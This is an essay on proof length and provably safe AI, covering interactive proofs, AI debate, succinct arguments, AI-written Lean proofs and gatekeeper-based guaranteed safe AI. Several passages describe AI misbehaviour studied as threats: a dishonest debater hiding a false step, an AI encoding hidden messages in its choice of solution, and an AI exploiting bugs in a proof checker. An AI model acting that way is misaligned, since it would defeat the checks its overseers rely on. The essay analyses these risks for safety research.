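Unlike heuristic arguments, interactive proofs ensure that accepted claims are true, apart from a tiny chance of error, by letting the checker ask a prover random questions. In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a polynomial-time checker can verify any claim that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory. This includes the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable, even if all its known written proofs are exponentially long. Safety properties of networks that compute with finite-precision numbers are also included, because a formula can describe the calculation bit by bit.

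The prover and the checker first turn each clause into a polynomial that is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. For example, "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Let p be the product of these polynomials. The values of p at all 2^n assignments add up to the number of satisfying assignments, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum is 0. The prover and the checker calculate modulo a prime larger than 2^n, so that a positive sum can't become 0.

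For the four clauses on a and b that no assignment satisfies, the conversation goes as follows:

1. The prover adds p(a, 0) and p(a, 1) and sends the result, 2a(1 − a). The checker confirms that its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 0.
2. The checker picks a random number for a, such as 5. The polynomial from step 1 gives −40 there, so the prover now has to show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = −40.
3. The prover sends p(5, b) as a polynomial in b. The checker confirms that its values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are both −20, add up to −40.
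4. The checker picks a random number for b, such as 3, and calculates p(5, 3) = 14,014 directly from the clauses. The prover's polynomial must give the same value.

If the formula were satisfiable, the prover would have to send a false polynomial in step 1. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false polynomial almost certainly has a wrong value at the random number, and the prover must defend that value in the next round. In the last step, the checker calculates the true value without the prover's help. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 5,000 clauses of three literals, a cheating prover succeeds with probability below 10^(−296).

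This guarantee doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it requires that the prover can't predict the checker's random numbers. A transcript therefore won't convince anyone who doubts that the numbers were random. The exchange also needs one round for each variable, and a fixed number of rounds would probably not be enough for all unsatisfiable formulas. The prover does most of the computation, because it has to add up exponentially many values unless the formula's structure allows a shortcut.

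### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who is right. If the question is whether a network satisfies a safety property, one debater can win by naming an input that violates it, which the judge checks by running the network once. If that debater names none, the judge can conclude that the network is safe only by assuming that the debater would have found a violation if one existed, and finding one is an NP-complete problem.

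Debate can also settle what a very long calculation would output. Suppose one debater claims that a verifier's run of 2^100 steps ends in "safe", and the other disagrees. The first debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The second says which half of the run contains an error, and they continue with that half. After 100 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The memory has to be small enough for the judge to handle, so debate can settle the same class of claims as interactive proofs.

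The judge's answer is correct if the honest debater plays well enough, but playing that well may require knowing the memory's contents at any point in a run of 2^100 steps. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the opponent does exponentially more. These debates apply only to calculations that take polynomially many steps.

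Beth Barnes and Christiano described another weakness in 2020. A dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that neither side can find the wrong step, even though the honest debater knows it exists.

### Long proofs that are cheap to check

Succinct arguments let a user check a proof that is too long to read. In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to do this in two stages. The prover first rewrites the proof in a redundant form in which any proof of a false claim contains errors in many places, so a few random checks will probably find one. The prover then hashes the rewritten proof into a short fingerprint and sends it before learning which places the user will check, which prevents the prover from changing the proof to suit the checks.

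If the rewritten proof has 2^40 blocks, or about a trillion, the prover can use 40 hash values of 32 bytes each to show that a block matches the fingerprint. Each check therefore takes 1,280 bytes, and a few hundred checks take less than a megabyte. Silvio Micali later removed the need for the prover and checker to exchange messages by deriving the checker's questions from the fingerprint.

The user learns that the claim is true unless the prover got very lucky or broke the hash function. This assumes that nobody can find two different texts with the same hash value, and Micali's version also assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one. Many modern systems have also relied on conjectures about error-correcting codes to keep their arguments short, but Crites and Stewart (2025) disproved several of these conjectures. Systems that use only proved bounds need more checks for the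 same level of security.

Succinct arguments could be useful for the proofs that network verifiers already produce. Marabou's proofs for the collision avoidance networks had about 13,000 leaves per property, and a succinct argument would let users confirm such a proof without reading every leaf. If the argument is also zero knowledge, a company could prove a property of a network while keeping its weights secret. But the prover still has to find and write the whole proof, and rewriting it as a succinct argument adds work. If a network's shortest branch-and-bound proof has 2^100 leaves, no one can produce that proof.

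## Does proof length rule out provably safe AI?

The lower bounds might seem to show that nobody can prove a powerful AI system safe. The strongest argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. Some safe neural networks have no short safety proofs.
2. The safety properties that people care about are among the hard ones.
3. No stronger proof system that people could use has short proofs of these properties.
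4. A safety guarantee has to include a proof about the neural network itself.

If all four are true, the AI systems that most need a guarantee can't have one. If any is false, proof length alone doesn't rule out a guarantee, though something else might.

### Networks without short proofs

Verifiers that split units and use the triangle relaxation provably need exponentially long proofs for some safe networks, even with clause learning. Showing that some safe networks have no short proofs in any possible proof system requires assuming the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP.

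OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis might make conjectures such as NP ≠ coNP less trustworthy, but even a proof that NP = coNP could be useless in practice if the polynomial bound on proof length were large enough. Similarly, Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every assignment on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

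Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Nobody should be more confident in NP ≠ coNP than in P ≠ NP, because the first implies the second. Still, the premise is hard to dispute, because it requires only that some hard networks exist.

### The properties people care about

The premise that the properties people want to prove are among the hard ones is a guess about an empirical question. It has some support, since the best verifiers still fail on many properties of small image classifiers. But a verifier can time out even when a short proof exists, and the proofs that verifiers find for trained networks are far shorter than the worst case.

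General-purpose models provide a better argument for the premise. Suppose a language model can correctly check whether any given assignment satisfies a CNF formula F. Then the claim "the model answers 'not satisfied' for every assignment" is true exactly when F is unsatisfiable. A proof of this claim, together with a proof that the model checks F correctly, would refute F. So a capable model can have properties that are hard to prove even if nobody designed its weights to encode a formula.

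However, no developer needs to prove this particular claim. A developer who wants to ensure that the model never gives a certain answer can block that answer with a line of code, which is easy to verify. A more realistic case is an agent that is allowed to run any program it judges harmless. The agent is safe only if no harmful program can pass its check, and that may be very hard to prove. The developer can avoid this problem too, by requiring a separate proof that each program is harmless before the agent runs it.

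By Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that follows from a theory's axioms has a proof, but the theorem puts no limit on the proof's length. It therefore doesn't answer the pessimistic argument, although supporters of formal verification sometimes invoke it. Steve Omohundro argues, more relevantly, in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a complex system without a formal safety proof is very likely to be unsafe. This is plausible for systems that people design, because an engineer who makes a system safe usually has a reason to think it is safe. For a trained network, the claim would require something like ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which is unproved.

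### What AI provers change

The claim that no usable stronger system helps is also a guess. Nobody has proved that any family of true statements lacks short proofs in Frege systems, and proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq allow much more powerful reasoning. An AI prover can't shorten the shortest proof in a given system, but it can do some of the writing. Until recently, people had to write most proofs in these strong systems by hand, which took too much work for most purposes.

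The seL4 microkernel, a small operating system core, shows how much work such proofs used to take. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its 8,700 lines of C code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year.

AI systems are much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is about 1.2 million lines per day, though AI-written proofs can contain many unnecessary lines.

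Claude has also proved properties of ordinary software, as described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and the verification company Theorem chose 123 open-source libraries that already had automated tests. Claude turned the tests into formal specifications and proved that the compiled code meets them. The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program always exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

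OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A 64-megabyte input has over 500 million bits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs. The proofs are still manageable because programmers build software from small parts, and a proof can show why each part works for all inputs at once.

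No theorem guarantees such a ratio for all code. A ten-line program could try every assignment to the variables of a formula F and crash if one satisfies it. The program never crashes if and only if F is unsatisfiable, so proving it safe is as hard as refuting F. The safety of most useful programs doesn't depend on a question like this, but the safety of some does.

### Long proofs and exponential proofs

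The length of a proof can be misleading, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It had 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable version. In the announcement, Alpöge called the argument "incredibly long" and predicted that people would greatly simplify it.

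Early attempts to shorten the proof failed. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that automatically removing unused code could cut only about 8% of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. But on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems with about 76,000 lines. An ordinary 12-core computer can build it in one to two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. The original proof was more than 200 times as long as necessary. So even if the first proof of a safety property is enormous, the property may still have a short one.

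Computers can check even the original proof quickly. Sutherland exported it as a 62-gigabyte file (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), which one independent checker accepted in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. People will take much longer to understand the argument. Sernau's team also released a documented edition with about 300,000 lines. But the 265-page guide linked from *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) only reduces the argument's main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

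Satisfiability (SAT) solvers have produced even larger proofs. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if you color every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c² will have the same color. There are about 10^2355 colorings, but the proof took up only 200 terabytes. In 2017, Heule proved that if you color every whole number from 1 to 161 using five colors, some a, b and a + b will have the same color. That proof took up two petabytes.

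For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts Georges Gonthier's Rocq proof of the four-color theorem at about 60,000 lines. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical branch-and-bound proof that uses one byte per leaf.

| Proof | Size |
|---|---|
| Four-color theorem | 60,000 lines |
| Riemann hypothesis, short version | 76,000 lines |
| seL4 microkernel | 200,000 lines |
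| Riemann hypothesis, original version | 17.4 million lines (62 gigabytes) |
| No crashes in 123 libraries | 180 million lines |
| Triples in two colors | 200 terabytes |
| Sums in five colors | 2 petabytes |
| Tree with 2^100 leaves | 1.3 × 10^15 petabytes |

The last proof would take about 130 trillion years to check at the speed of the faster checker for the Riemann hypothesis. The largest real proof in the table is two petabytes, or about 2^51 bytes. A proof that starts at one byte and doubles with each undecided unit reaches that size at 51 units.

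Each of these proofs covers a single theorem, so none of them shows how proof length grows across a family of statements. For software, the two ratios of a few dozen lines of proof per line of code suggest that proofs grow roughly in proportion to the code. Nobody has comparable figures for large neural networks, and none of the proofs in the table is about one.

Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to success with trained networks. Mathematicians usually believe a conjecture because it fits a larger pattern. A trained network may be safe without any such pattern, and then even a much better prover would have no short proof to find. And if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time prover will miss some short proofs, at least in resolution and several stronger systems.

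### Trusting proofs that nobody reads

A proof that only a machine can follow is useful only if people trust the checker. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark points out that a proof is much easier to check than to find, and that a checker for one formal language takes only 350 lines of Python. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann similarly argues in *Prediction* (2025) that if a language model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

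Aaronson warns in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that bugs in Lean's checker have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining problems. Using several independent checkers greatly reduces this risk. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers that accepted the proof come with proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming the standard axioms of set theory.

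Someone also has to check that the proof establishes the right claim. The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is only a few lines long, and experts had checked it carefully before the proof existed, but most claims about AI safety have no such statement.

### Proofs about code and actions

Some guarantees don't require a proof about the network. If an AI system writes a program, a proof that the program is correct doesn't depend on how the AI works. A person writes the specification, the AI writes both the code and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof. Tegmark calls this "vericoding" in another talk, *Provably Safe AI*.

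Tegmark also proposes translating what a network has learned into code. In a small experiment, he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers and used an automated tool to extract a Python program from it. They then proved that the program correctly adds numbers of any length.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports verified software but doubts that it can replace machine learning. He argues that explicit programs won't match neural networks at the tasks networks do best, so people will keep using networks and have to deal with their risks. He also considers it unstable to rely on AI tools that only answer questions, because someone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying out the answer.

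In guaranteed safe AI (GSAI), which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, a powerful AI system may propose actions but can't carry them out directly. The proposal has three components:

- a safety specification, which defines what must not happen
- a world model, which describes what could happen as a result of each action
- a verifier, which checks that an action meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability

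In Omohundro's version, the AI has to submit a proof with every proposed action. A gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is missing or wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", even for models with only a few billion parameters. This is the criticism of GSAI closest to the proof length lower bounds. Ammann largely agrees but replies that GSAI needs no guarantee about a large model's weights. The guarantee concerns the proposed output and the world model.

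If an AI needs a proof that an action is safe before it may act, it can't take a safe action whose shortest proof is too long. This makes the system less useful but no less safe, provided it can safely do without the action. For example, a chemistry lab can skip an experiment, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying.

For such machines, Ammann describes a design with a simple backup controller. The gatekeeper only has to check that the backup controller could still take over after the next step or two, rather than prove that the AI's plan is safe forever.

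Suppose an AI drives a car toward a wall at 10 meters per second, and the backup controller can brake at 5 meters per second squared. The car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. If it is 12 meters from the wall and the AI's next command would hold its speed for 0.1 seconds, the car will end up 11 meters away and can still stop, so the gatekeeper allows the command. It allows the same command at 11 meters. At 10 meters, the command would leave too little room to stop, so the backup controller brakes. The proof that the car stops in time is equally short for every AI, but it assumes that the brakes work and the road isn't icy.

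### Objections about modeling the world

Most published criticism of GSAI concerns assumptions like these. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain bugs, but the proof did not cover defective transistors or the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

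Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. A model that allows everything that can happen, and some things that can't, still supports valid guarantees. Linear relaxations of ReLUs work the same way. Monitors can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup system if they disagree.

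Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he doubts that such models can be both valid and precise enough to be useful, and he asks for a demonstration project. He also remarks that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need monitors. But a monitor can be useful even when the proof is correct, because the world model may be wrong.

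The difficulty of proving safety depends on the exact claim, as the dispute over DNA synthesis shows. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that AI systems should produce biochemical designs only if the designs are "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

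In their replies, Ammann and Omohundro defend easier claims. Ammann suggests comparing each of a virus's proteins with every protein on the surface of human cells, to check whether any can help the virus enter them. This would reject some useful gene therapies but would not require simulating a body. Omohundro says that a safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. He says the aim was never to determine automatically which sequences are safe.

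A proof of Omohundro's claim can be short, because the machine only has to compare each sequence with the list. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and their decisions would not be proofs. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about the original claim, but they don't refute the narrower one.

These objections would all remain even if every true statement had a one-line proof. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems but argued that modeling and specification were the harder part. The proofs of 2026 support the prediction about theorems. Ammann expects AI to help with models too, by suggesting changes and looking for cases that a specification misses, while people check the result. No result as striking as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has yet shown that this works for complex physical systems.

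Supporters and critics also disagree about scope. Ammann considers GSAI suitable for areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite closed systems to argue that GSAI is feasible, and general-purpose AI to argue that it is necessary. This criticism seems fair if GSAI is meant as a complete solution, but Ammann says it isn't one. The criticism is weaker against using GSAI to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI.

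### How proof length comes back

Even if nobody has to verify the network, proof length can limit what a gatekeeper can check. Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, partly because small errors in a model grow over time. Longer periods also require longer proofs, unless an induction argument covers every step at once. Ammann suggests letting a system run for a limited time and shutting it down unless somebody verifies it again before time runs out.

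One defense against hidden messages makes the problem of proof length worse. An AI that can choose among many correct solutions could use its choice to send information or plant something harmful. Ammann therefore suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

Proving that a solution is correct is often easy, but proving that no other solution exists can be as hard as refuting any CNF formula. Take a formula F and add a new variable y. Suppose a solution is acceptable in either of two cases:

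- y and all the variables of F are true
- y is false and the other variables satisfy F

Setting every variable to true is always a solution, and it is the only solution exactly when F is unsatisfiable. Setting y to false turns any resolution proof of uniqueness into a refutation of F that is at most as long. So if F has no short resolution refutation, uniqueness has no short resolution proof. Instead of requiring a unique solution, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice can contain, which gives up some rigor to make verification easier.

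Ammann says world models may also contain small neural networks. Any guarantee that relies on one has to account for its behavior, so the usual limits on verifying neural networks apply.

### Which obstacle comes first

For each property in the table, the second column names the first thing that would stop someone from proving it today.

| Property | First obstacle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-ReLU collision avoidance network gives permitted advice | none for the standard tests | verifiers settle all of them |
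| Small changes to an image don't change the label that a small classifier gives it | finding a proof | verifiers time out on some cases, which may or may not have short proofs |
| A file-reading library never crashes on inputs under 64 megabytes | cost of the proof | AI has made this affordable for many libraries |
| A self-driving car always leaves enough room to brake | world model | roads can be icy and brakes can fail |
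| A DNA synthesizer makes only approved sequences | physical security | someone could tamper with the machine |
| A solution is the only one that meets its specification | proof length | this can be as hard as refuting any CNF formula |
| A successor that uses a much stronger theory never proves a false safety property | proof length, if no optimal proof system exists | the agent would have no polynomial-length proof of this |
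| No prompt of up to 1,000 word pieces makes a language model print a certain password | bounds on the network | verifiers can't yet track so many inputs through a complete model |
| A chatbot never misinforms anyone | specification | a true statement can mislead when it lacks context |
| An AI agent causes no harm | specification | nobody has an exact definition of harm, or a model that predicts all the effects of an action |
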